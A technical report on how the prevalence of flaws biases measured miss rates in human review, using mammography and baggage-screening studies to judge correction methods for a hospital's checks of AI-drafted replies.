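(The abstract of the published study says that the original radiologists correctly cleared 323 of the 379 healthy women, or 85%, but also gives the rate as 98%. The right count is 373, as in the main text. With 323, the hospital would have recalled 288 women, but the original radiologists had flagged only 258.)

Without AI, misses and false alarms changed in the direction expected from the difference in prevalence. The researchers think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became readier to recall women. But the fall in d', calculated here from the published counts, suggests that the radiologists also discriminated less well in the study. They had no earlier mammograms, biopsy history or reports of symptoms, and they had not made the original decisions themselves.

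The sizes of the threshold and discrimination effects depend on the ROC slope. If the study radiologists had only become as strict as the original ones, they would have caught about 51% of the cancers with a slope of 0.5, and only 21% with a slope of 1. The original radiologists caught 61%. A change in threshold could explain the whole difference only if the slope were about 0.35, which is lower than nearly all the slopes that Swets collected. With a slope of 0.5, the study radiologists' lower threshold raised their hit rate by about 30 percentage points, and their poorer discrimination lowered it by about 10. The 20-point gap in misses therefore understates the effect of the threshold. VIPER and DMIST differed in much the same way.

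Even the 30 points may not all be due to prevalence. Unnecessary recalls have no consequences in a study, so the radiologists might have recalled more women than they would at work, whatever the prevalence.

The AI results show that tools can also move the threshold. The researchers set the AI system's cut-off to match the false-alarm rate of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. When the radiologists saw its assessments, their false-alarm rate fell from 33% to 14% and they missed more cancers, even though half the women still had cancer. The AI session always came second, so practice may have contributed. If software highlights doubtful passages for the hospital's reviewers at work, it should do so in the test too.

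### Test items that are harder or easier than usual

The test items may also differ from ordinary ones. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017), 83 US radiologists each read one of four test sets in which 14% or 28% of women had cancer. Some later read a fifth set, in which 14% had cancer. The radiologists missed 17% to 28% of the cancers, depending on the set. In their own clinics, where about 0.5% of women had cancer, they missed only 13%.

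The prevalence effect appears reversed here because the test cases were harder. The radiologists who originally read the same mammograms in clinics missed 17% to 27% of the cancers, almost exactly as many as the participants missed in the test. The mammograms of healthy women were also unusual, because the original radiologists had recalled 38% to 53% of these women, whereas the participants recalled only about 9% of healthy women in their own clinics.

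Radiologists missed the same cancers about equally often in both settings, but this does not rule out an effect of prevalence. Participants took the test on ordinary computers with digitised films, which may have made cancers harder to see and cancelled out a benefit from higher prevalence. Different radiologists had also done most of the original readings.

The same study also gives evidence on whether a test can at least rank reviewers. Across all the sets, the correlation between a radiologist's hit rate in the test and in the clinic was only 0.15. It was 0.46 for the two sets with fewer and harder cancers, when the test was scored against the cases that experts would have recalled. Chance alone would weaken such correlations considerably, because a hit rate based on 15 cancers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

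Reviewers may also recognise planted flaws as planted. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) point out that airport screeners should not be able to find a projected threat just by noticing artefacts in the projection. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) describe three kinds of artefact: a gun may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, lie at an odd angle in a neatly packed bag, or be unrealistically distorted. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) examine the effects of such artefacts and strategies for improvement.

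A planted error in a draft can stand out in similar ways. If someone changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg but leaves "half a tablet" in the next sentence, a reviewer can catch the error without knowing the right dose. Suppose a fifth of planted errors have such giveaways, and reviewers catch all of these but miss 30% of the rest. The measured miss rate is then 24%. Planting the errors more sparsely would not help, because they would be just as recognisable.

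The hospital could test for this by editing some sound drafts in the same way without making them wrong, for example by replacing a correct sentence with another correct one. If reviewers flag the edited drafts more often than untouched sound drafts, they are probably reacting to signs of editing.

### The spectrum effect

Even a blood test with a fixed cut-off can miss a larger share of cases where a disease is rarer. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases have no sharp boundary with health and measurements contain some error, so a test goes wrong mostly on people close to the cut-off. Where the disease is rare, a larger share of those who have it tend to be borderline cases. The resulting variation in a test's hit rate and false-alarm rate between populations is called the spectrum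 effect.

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this with a disease that was present whenever some quantity, such as blood glucose, exceeded a set value. When 20% of people had the disease and the quantity varied smoothly across the population, the test caught 85% of cases and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy people. At the same prevalence, but with the sick and the healthy in two well-separated groups, it caught 98% and raised false alarms on 1%. A study can create such a separation by recruiting patients from a hospital and healthy people from the community.

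The same thing could happen with AI drafts. Suppose drafts vary in how inaccurate they are, and a draft counts as flawed beyond a certain point. The hospital tests its reviewers on drafts from an old AI model, half of which are flawed, and they make 7% errors of each kind. A better model then reduces the share of flawed drafts to 0.3%, and most of the remaining ones are only just bad enough to count. If inaccuracy follows a normal curve that has moved without changing width, the reviewers will now miss 19% of flawed drafts and raise false alarms on only 0.12% of sound ones, with exactly the same standards and skill as before. (This assumes random errors of judgement about 22% as large as the variation between drafts, which reproduces the 7%.)

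This would look like a higher threshold to an analyst. The flag-rate correction with a slope of 1 would give a miss rate of 53%, even if the hospital knew the new false-alarm rate exactly. The correction is much safer if the hospital plants errors in drafts from the model it currently uses, because the test and the work then have the same kind of sound drafts. The planted errors still have to be about as serious and as subtle as natural ones.

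The spectrum effect can be hard to separate from a change in behaviour, even with good data from real work. *Empirical evidence that disease prevalence may affect the performance of diagnostic tests* (Willis, 2012) describes a UK emergency department where radiographers put a red dot on X-rays they thought looked abnormal, and junior doctors then read all the X-rays.

| | Red dot | No red dot |
|---|---|---|
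| Share of X-rays that were abnormal | 77% | 13% |
| Doctors' miss rate | 4% | 22% |
| Doctors' false-alarm rate | 44% | 8% |

Willis thinks the doctors probably demanded less evidence when they saw a dot. His evidence is the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a doctor flags an abnormal X-ray divided by the odds that the doctor flags a normal one. It was 37 with a dot and 36 without, as expected if the doctors had moved along a single ROC curve. But the 95% interval for the 37 runs from 4 to 101, so the close match may be luck.

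The radiographers could also have produced the pattern by how they sorted the X-rays. They presumably put dots on the most obvious abnormalities and on the normal X-rays that looked most suspicious. Even doctors who ignored the dots would then have missed fewer abnormalities and raised more false alarms among the marked X-rays. Willis acknowledges that differences between the two groups of patients might explain some of the result. The same problem would arise if an AI monitor chose which items people review.

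### Designs that separate the causes

The hospital can learn something from comparing misses and false alarms between the test and ordinary work:

| How the test differs from ordinary work | Misses in the test | False alarms in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws are more common, so reviewers lower their threshold | Fewer | More |
| Planted flaws are easier to spot | Fewer | Same |
| Sound items are trickier | Same | More |
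| Reviewers have less information | More | More |

But several differences usually occur together, so comparing the two rates is not enough to identify the cause. For example, easy flaws combined with sound items that are easily mistaken for flawed ones look just like a lower threshold.

Using the same items in both settings removes differences between items. Evans and colleagues did this, and so did Gur and Soh. But stakes, tools and time pressure can still differ along with prevalence.

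Varying prevalence within one setting isolates the effect of prevalence if the items are equally difficult at every level. Boone and colleagues went through 11,247 abstracts of medical research up to March 2010 and found only three studies that varied prevalence, two of which used the same chest images. In the third, six readers looked for blood clots in the lungs on angiograms. Their hit rate rose from 60% to 75% when prevalence increased from 20% to 60%. This design cannot measure the effect of the setting, because the readers stay in the laboratory throughout.

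Reusing natural flaws as seeds keeps the flaws realistic and makes artefacts less likely. The hospital could take old drafts that contained serious errors, change the names, and put them back into the queue. It should include errors discovered only after the reply was sent as well as errors that reviewers caught, because the caught ones are likely to be easier to spot. Even this mixture leaves out errors that nobody discovered.

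To separate the effect of prevalence from that of the setting, the hospital could combine these designs by planting errors from the same pool in three places. Suppose reviewers miss 7% of errors in the usual test at 50% prevalence, 14% in a test session at 5%, and 20% in ordinary work with enough planted errors to bring prevalence to 5%. On the z-score scale, the hit rate falls by 0.40 between the two tests because of prevalence, and by another 0.24 between the 5% test and ordinary work because of the setting. Prevalence would then account for a little over 60% of the total drop.

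Estimating the effect of the setting takes a lot of data. With 50 errors in each of the two low-prevalence conditions, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.30, which is larger than the effect itself. The hospital would need around 450 errors in each condition to reduce the standard error to 0.10.

The hospital often doesn't need to know how much of the gap is due to prevalence and how much to setting. If it only wants the miss rate in ordinary work, realistic flaws planted sparsely in that work capture both effects together. The split matters if the hospital wants to use a threshold shift from another study, or to apply a shift measured in the test room to ordinary work. Knowing the split also helps in choosing a remedy, since giving reviewers better access to patients' records would do little to lower a threshold that is too high.

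### From images to text and code

Nearly all of this evidence, like the pooled search experiments, comes from people looking at images. All 12 studies that Boone and colleagues reviewed concern medical images or endoscopy. A cancer is in the image being examined, but some errors in a draft can be found only by checking the patient's record. A person reviewing code can run it, and may rely on automated tests to find mistakes. In such work, the miss rate may depend more on whether people check than on how much evidence they need before flagging something.

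We have no good reason to assume the threshold shift is the same size for text or code as for mammograms or baggage. Even its direction is uncertain, given the reversal that Levari and colleagues found. The hospital therefore has to measure the shift on its own drafts, and a company that reviews code has to measure it on code.

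## How much error each correction leaves

Checking a correction requires both an enriched test and a miss rate measured in ordinary work. Such pairs are rare. In 2013, Evans and colleagues, who had planted cancers in ordinary mammography work, knew of no other prevalence study that had followed cases with known answers through normal work at low prevalence. Two other mammography projects come close enough to be useful: VIPER with the DMIST trial, and the Swedish rereading of old screening mammograms.

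All the predictions below are this report's own calculations from published averages. None of the studies reports them.

### Predicting the clinic from the test

In the clinic where Evans and colleagues planted their cases, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. With no correction, the laboratory session predicts 12%. For the flag-rate correction, the false-alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, so z(F) fell from −0.613 to −0.842, a drop of 0.229. Since z(0.88) is 1.175, the predicted z(H) in the clinic is

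- 1.175 − 0.229 = 0.946 with a slope of 1, or 17% misses
- 1.175 − 0.6 × 0.229 = 1.038 with a slope of 0.6, or 15% misses.

Correcting with the ideal threshold produces a much larger error, in the opposite direction. The radiologists' d' in the laboratory was 1.79, and going from 50% to 1% prevalence adds 4.60 to ln β, so the ideal threshold rises by 4.60/1.79, or 2.57. This gives a z(H) of −1.40 and a predicted miss rate of 92%.

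For VIPER, the calculation starts from the set with the highest prevalence, 45.6%, and uses only the false-alarm rate from DMIST. On digital mammograms, radiologists had a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 47% in the VIPER set, and a false-alarm rate of 9% in DMIST, so z(F) fell by 1.266. With a slope of 1, the predicted z(H) is 0.674 − 1.266 = −0.592, or 72% misses. With a slope of 0.6, it is −0.085, or 53% misses. The observed miss rate was 43%. On film, the same steps give miss rates of 66% with a slope of 1 and 48% with a slope of 0.6, and the observed rate was 56%.

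The Swedish comparison comes from Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. In the enriched reading without AI, radiologists caught 81% of cancers and raised false alarms on 33% of healthy women. The original radiologists had recalled 6 of the 379 healthy women, or 1.6%. The predicted miss rate in ordinary screening is 79% with a slope of 1 and 56% with a slope of 0.6, but the original radiologists missed 39%.

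This last result depends heavily on the natural false-alarm rate. The misprinted count in the paper's abstract implies a rate of 15% instead of 1.6%. With a 15% rate and a slope of 1, the correction predicts 39% misses, exactly the observed rate. An analyst who relied on the abstract would have concluded that the correction worked perfectly, when its prediction with the correct rate is 40 points too high.

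The table gives each method's predicted miss rate, with the error in percentage points in brackets. The ideal-threshold calculation for the Swedish study assumes a natural prevalence of about 1%, as in the Danish screening data in *Screening mammography: benefit of double reading by breast density*, where 578 of 54,808 women had cancer.

| | Planted cancers | VIPER to DMIST, digital | VIPER to DMIST, film | Swedish rereading |
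|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed misses** | **30%** | **43%** | **56%** | **39%** |
| No correction | 12% (−18) | 25% (−18) | 23% (−33) | 19% (−20) |
| Flag rate, slope 1 | 17% (−13) | 72% (+29) | 66% (+10) | 79% (+40) |
| Flag rate, slope 0.6 | 15% (−15) | 53% (+10) | 48% (−8) | 56% (+17) |
| Ideal threshold | 92% (+62) | 100% (+57) | 100% (+44) | 99% (+60) |
| Three levels, log-odds line | – | 43% (0) | 44% (−12) | – |
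| Three levels, raw-prevalence line | – | 34% (−9) | 33% (−23) | – |

Without correction, the estimates are always too low, by an average of 22 points. The flag-rate correction with a slope of 1 does no better, and its estimates are off by an average of 23 points in either direction. A slope of 0.6 reduces the average error to between 12 and 13 points, which still leaves the hospital quite uncertain about a miss rate that might be 20% or 40%.

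The ideal threshold is useless for predicting miss rates here. Multiplying the shift by a fraction k would help only if the analyst knew k. To reproduce the observed misses, k would have to be 0.25 for the planted cancers, 0.08 for digital mammograms in DMIST, and 0.17 for both the film mammograms in DMIST and the Swedish study. In their dot-counting experiment, Zheng and colleagues found shifts 70% to 80% as large as the ideal. Using those values for k would predict that radiologists miss 73% to 81% of the planted cancers.

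On the digital and film columns, the log-odds line through VIPER's three levels is off by an average of 6 points, compared with 9 for the flag-rate correction with a slope of 0.6 and 16 for the raw-prevalence line. But much of the log-odds line's exact match for digital images is luck, and both versions of the flag-rate correction are closer on film. The digital and film columns also come from the same radiologists and the same trial, so the table contains less independent evidence than four separate studies would.

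### Why the flag-rate correction errs in both directions

The correction assumes that reviewers stay on the same ROC curve. To allow for a change of curve, one can add a term, Δ:

z(H_nat) = z(H_test) + s[z(F_nat) − z(F_test)] + Δ.

Δ is positive if reviewers catch more flaws at work than the test curve predicts for their false-alarm rate, and negative if they catch fewer. The correction sets Δ to zero. With a slope of 0.6, the observed results imply a Δ of −0.51 for the planted cancers, +0.26 for digital mammograms, −0.20 for film and +0.43 for the Swedish study.

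When reviewers discriminate better at work than in the test, they can raise fewer false alarms without losing hits. The correction attributes the whole drop in false alarms to a higher threshold, so it subtracts hits that the reviewers never lost. This probably happened in the Swedish study, where only the original radiologists had the women's histories. When reviewers discriminate worse at work, the correction is too small, as in the earlier example of reflexive approvals.

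The results for the planted cancers would fit worse discrimination in the clinic than in the laboratory, because the miss rate rose by 18 points while the false-alarm rate fell by only 7. Radiologists had much the same information in both settings, including computer-aided detection marks and, for 46% of the cases, earlier mammograms. So the clinic had no obvious advantage to offset any loss of attention or time.

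But chance could also explain much of this shortfall. The clinic's 20% false-alarm rate comes from 10 of 50 planted sound cases, which gives a 95% interval of 10% to 34%. If the true rate was 10%, the correction with a slope of 1 would have predicted 31% misses, almost exactly the observed rate. The 13-point gap is not statistically significant after allowing for sampling error in all the rates. The clinic could have measured its false-alarm rate far more precisely from the thousands of ordinary mammograms it read over the same nine months, if the planted sound cases were typical of them.

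DMIST data can be used to test the explanation because the trial measured AUC as well as hits and false alarms. Discriminability was better in the trial than in VIPER's highest-prevalence set for digital mammograms (AUC 0.78 versus 0.71) and worse for film (0.68 versus 0.74). As the explanation implies, the correction with a slope of 0.6 predicts too many misses for digital mammograms and too few for film.

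The trial's AUC also suggests a slope of about 0.5, because a straight line in z-scores can match a hit rate of 57%, a false-alarm rate of 9% and an AUC of 0.78 only with roughly that slope. The film results imply about the same slope. However, Gallas and colleagues caution that DMIST pooled the scores of different radiologists, which can bias AUC downwards. If the true AUC for digital images was 0.80, the slope would be 0.6.

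### Individual decisions and joint ones

In the Swedish study, much of the error arose after the individual readings, when two radiologists discussed each mammogram that either reader had flagged. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues report the results of both stages.

| | Original screening | Enriched reading, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy women flagged by either reader | 17 | 126 |
| Healthy women recalled after discussion | 6 | 124 |
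| Cancers flagged by either reader | 241 | 318 |
| Cancers recalled after discussion | 232 | 307 |

In original screening, the discussion cleared 11 of 17 healthy women but also dismissed 9 cancers. In the enriched reading, it cleared only 2 of 126 healthy women and dismissed 11 cancers. The original radiologists may have had a better basis for clearing women, such as their histories, or they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The discussion worked so differently in the two settings that one ROC curve cannot describe both.

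The correction is much more accurate when applied to the flags before discussion. With a slope of 0.6, it predicts that the original readers would miss 41% of cancers, and they actually missed 36%. With a slope of 1, it predicts 61%. An organisation with a second stage of review should therefore correct the individual decisions first and measure the second stage separately.

### When only the threshold moves

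All these comparisons mix a change of threshold with other differences between test and work. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* (Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2019) came closer to changing only the threshold. Five experienced radiologists read the same 200 cases, 20 of them with cancer, in three sessions at least two months apart. They could recall as many cases as they liked in the first session, at most 30 in the second, and at most 20 in the third. They could change earlier decisions to stay within the limit.

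The five radiologists' average hit rate fell from 82% to 67% and then 53%, and their average false-alarm rate fell from 19% to 8% and then 6%. Predicting the second and third sessions from the first gives the following miss rates.

| | Predicted, slope 1 | Predicted, slope 0.6 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 30 recalls | 34% | 27% | 33% |
| At most 20 recalls | 42% | 32% | 47% |

A slope of 1 works better here, although a slope of about 0.5 fits DMIST and 0.6 worked in the baggage trial. The slope estimate is rough because it comes from only 20 cancers. Still, 0.6 is not a safe standard value, even within mammography.

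Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues concluded that the limits made radiologists perform worse, partly because the median AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.75. That fall seems to come mostly from the loss of confidence ratings. The radiologists rated only the cases they recalled, so the tighter limit left 180 cases with no score to rank them by. An AUC calculated only from yes-or-no decisions is (1 + H − F)/2, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The median rates in the last session give (1 + 0.55 − 0.05)/2, or 0.75. The radiologists' d' stayed between about 1.7 and 1.8, so their ability may not have changed much.

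The correction was much less reliable for individuals. With a slope of 1, its estimates for the last session ranged from 28 points too low for one radiologist to 9 points too high for another. Each radiologist read 20 cancers, the minimum Gallas and colleagues recommend per reader. A hospital would need many more than 20 planted errors per reviewer to correct each reviewer's miss rate separately.

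### What each approach assumes and costs

The approaches can go wrong in different ways, and more data does not fix all of them.

| Approach | Main assumption | Likely error | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal threshold | Reviewers respond fully to prevalence, with the same payoffs in the test and at work | Far too many misses | One enriched test |
| Flag rate | Reviewers stay on one ROC curve of known slope | Too few misses if they discriminate worse at work, too many if better | One enriched test and a count of flags |
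| Several levels | The trend continues below the lowest level tested, and the test resembles the work | Either way; too few misses if reviewers give up checking | About 6,200 drafts for 100 errors each at 50%, 10% and 2% |
| Sparse seeds | Planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones | Usually somewhat too few misses | Little extra reading, but about 7,100 ordinary drafts for 50 seeds at 1% |

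The combined design's estimate of the overall miss rate relies on the same assumptions as sparse seeding. Its estimates of the miss rate for each kind of error also rely on the assumption that rarity has the same effect on every kind.

The setting can bias the enriched approaches in either direction. Radiologists in *The "laboratory" effect* did better in the clinic, while the readers studied by Soh and colleagues tended to do better in the test. A test can also be highly repeatable but still biased. When Soh and colleagues had five other readers take the same test twice under identical conditions, the median hit rate was 70% and the median false-alarm rate was 18% both times, but this doesn't show how close those rates were to the readers' performance at work.

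### When a biased estimate is better

An unbiased estimate from a handful of flaws can be further from the truth than a slightly biased one from a thousand. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value, takes account of both problems:

mean squared error = bias² + standard error².

Suppose the hospital's reviewers miss 30% of errors in ordinary work and the true ROC slope is 1. Ten reviewers take the enriched test, which gives 1,000 judgements of flawed drafts and 1,000 of sound ones. The hospital wrongly assumes a slope of 0.6, so its corrected estimate averages 18%, which is 12 points too low. If it instead planted flaws sparsely, at 1% prevalence, it would measure a miss rate of about 23% if the log-odds line holds, which is 7 points too low. An estimate based on finding 50 natural errors would have no bias.

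| Estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched test, no correction | −23 | 0.8 | 530 | 23 |
| Flag rate, slope of 0.6 assumed | −12 | 2.0 | 148 | 12 |
| 50 sparse seeds at 1% | −7 | 6.0 | 84 | 9 |
| 50 natural errors | 0 | 6.5 | 42 | 6.5 |

The uncorrected test is by far the most precise but has the largest mean squared error. Four sparse seeds would have a smaller one, at 49 + 1,771/4, or about 492. Eighteen sparse seeds would have a smaller error than the correction that uses the wrong slope.

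The ranking would change if the hospital knew that the slope was 1 and that discriminability stayed the same. The corrected estimate would then have no bias and a standard error of about 3.3 points, for a mean squared error of 11. The hospital would need about 190 natural errors to do as well, and no number of seeds at 1% would be enough because they are biased. The corrected estimate would beat 50 sparse seeds only if its bias were less than about 9 points. With a slope of 0.6, its error was 8, 10, 15 and 17 points in the four mammography comparisons. Those errors are partly due to chance, but they don't make it safe to assume a bias below 9 points.

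So the correction makes most sense when seeds are very few or slow to collect. With five seeds, the standard error would be about 19 points, and even a correction with a bias of 12 points would be more accurate on average. A company that replaces its AI model every few weeks may never collect more than five seeds from any one model.

### Combining the two estimates

A hospital that has both estimates might average them. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, studied this problem mainly for medical trials, where researchers have a small randomised experiment and a larger but less trustworthy set of observational data. If the two estimates are independent, the weight on the biased one that minimises mean squared error is

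λ = σ_u² / (μ² + σ_u² + σ_b²),

where μ is the bias, and σ_u and σ_b are the standard errors of the unbiased and biased estimates.

With 50 natural errors and the correction that is 12 points too low, λ is 42/(144 + 42 + 4), or 0.22. Giving the corrected estimate 22% of the weight would cut the mean squared error from 42 to 33. If the correction had no bias, the same standard errors would give it 91% of the weight. So the best weight depends mostly on the bias, which the hospital doesn't know.

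The hospital could estimate the bias by subtracting one estimate from the other, but the standard error of the difference is √(42 + 4), or 6.8 points, slightly larger than the 6.5 points for the natural errors alone. Oberst and colleagues point out that estimating the bias this way is at least as hard as estimating the original quantity, and that no method of combining the two estimates can beat the unbiased one at every possible level of bias.

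They tested several methods that choose the weight from the data. In a simulation where both estimates had the same standard error, their own simple method helped when the bias was below about two standard errors. Most of the methods did worst when the bias was between three and five standard errors, which is large enough to do damage but still hard to detect reliably. Averaging makes sense for the hospital only if it has an outside reason to think the correction's bias is small, such as a good match in an earlier period when it had plenty of seeds.

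### Reporting a range

Reporting a single corrected number hides most of this uncertainty. One alternative is to give the range between the two slopes that Sterchi and colleagues recommend, 0.5 and 1. In the four mammography comparisons, however, the observed miss rate fell inside that range only once:

| | Predicted, slopes 0.5 to 1 | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted cancers | 14–17% | 30% |
| VIPER to DMIST, digital | 48–72% | 43% |
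| VIPER to DMIST, film | 44–66% | 56% |
| Swedish rereading | 49–79% | 39% |

The range has to allow for both sampling error and a change of ROC curve. One way to allow for a change of curve is to let Δ vary between −0.5 and +0.5, which roughly covers the values in these comparisons. For the hospital, with a false-alarm rate of 7% in the test and 0.76% at work, the range of estimated miss rates then widens as follows.

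| What the range allows for | One reviewer's test (100 flawed, 100 sound drafts) | Ten reviewers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Slope between 0.5 and 1 | 16–30% | 16–30% |
| Sampling error as well | 8–50% | 13–37% |
| A Δ between −0.5 and +0.5 as well | 3–69% | 5–56% |

The last row is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that all three sources of error are at their worst together. A bigger test helps less than one might hope, because ten times as many judgements narrow the interval in the middle row considerably but leave the one in the last row very wide. By comparison, 15 misses among 50 sparse seeds give an interval of 18% to 45%, before any adjustment for the remaining difference in prevalence.

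The true curve may also not be straight on z-score axes, but the hospital can bound the miss rate without assuming that it is. As the threshold rises, the hit rate cannot increase. It also should not fall proportionally faster than the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer could lower both in the same proportion by ignoring some flags at random. If the enriched test gives a hit rate of 93% at a false-alarm rate of 7%, then at a false-alarm rate of 0.76% the hit rate must lie between 10% (93% × 0.76/7) and 93%, which puts the miss rate between 7% and 90%.

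Confidence ratings narrow these bounds. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that reviewers confidently flag 87% of flawed drafts and 2% of sound ones. Then at a false-alarm rate of 0.76%, the hit rate is between 33% (87% × 0.76/2) and 87%, so the miss rate is between 13% and 67%. Ratings that reach lower false-alarm rates would narrow the bounds further. But like the slope range, these bounds assume that reviewers tell flawed drafts from sound ones equally well in the test and at work.

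A useful report would therefore give the raw result and its prevalence first, then the corrected range and its assumptions. The hospital might write that its reviewers missed 7% of planted errors when half the drafts contained one. It would add that their false-alarm rate at work implies a miss rate of 16% to 30% for slopes between 0.5 and 1, and that the true rate could be from 5% to 56% after allowing for sampling error and a change in discriminability. If confidence ratings narrowed the slope to between 0.55 and 0.65, the first range would shrink to 17% to 20%, but the hospital should still give the wider range beside it.
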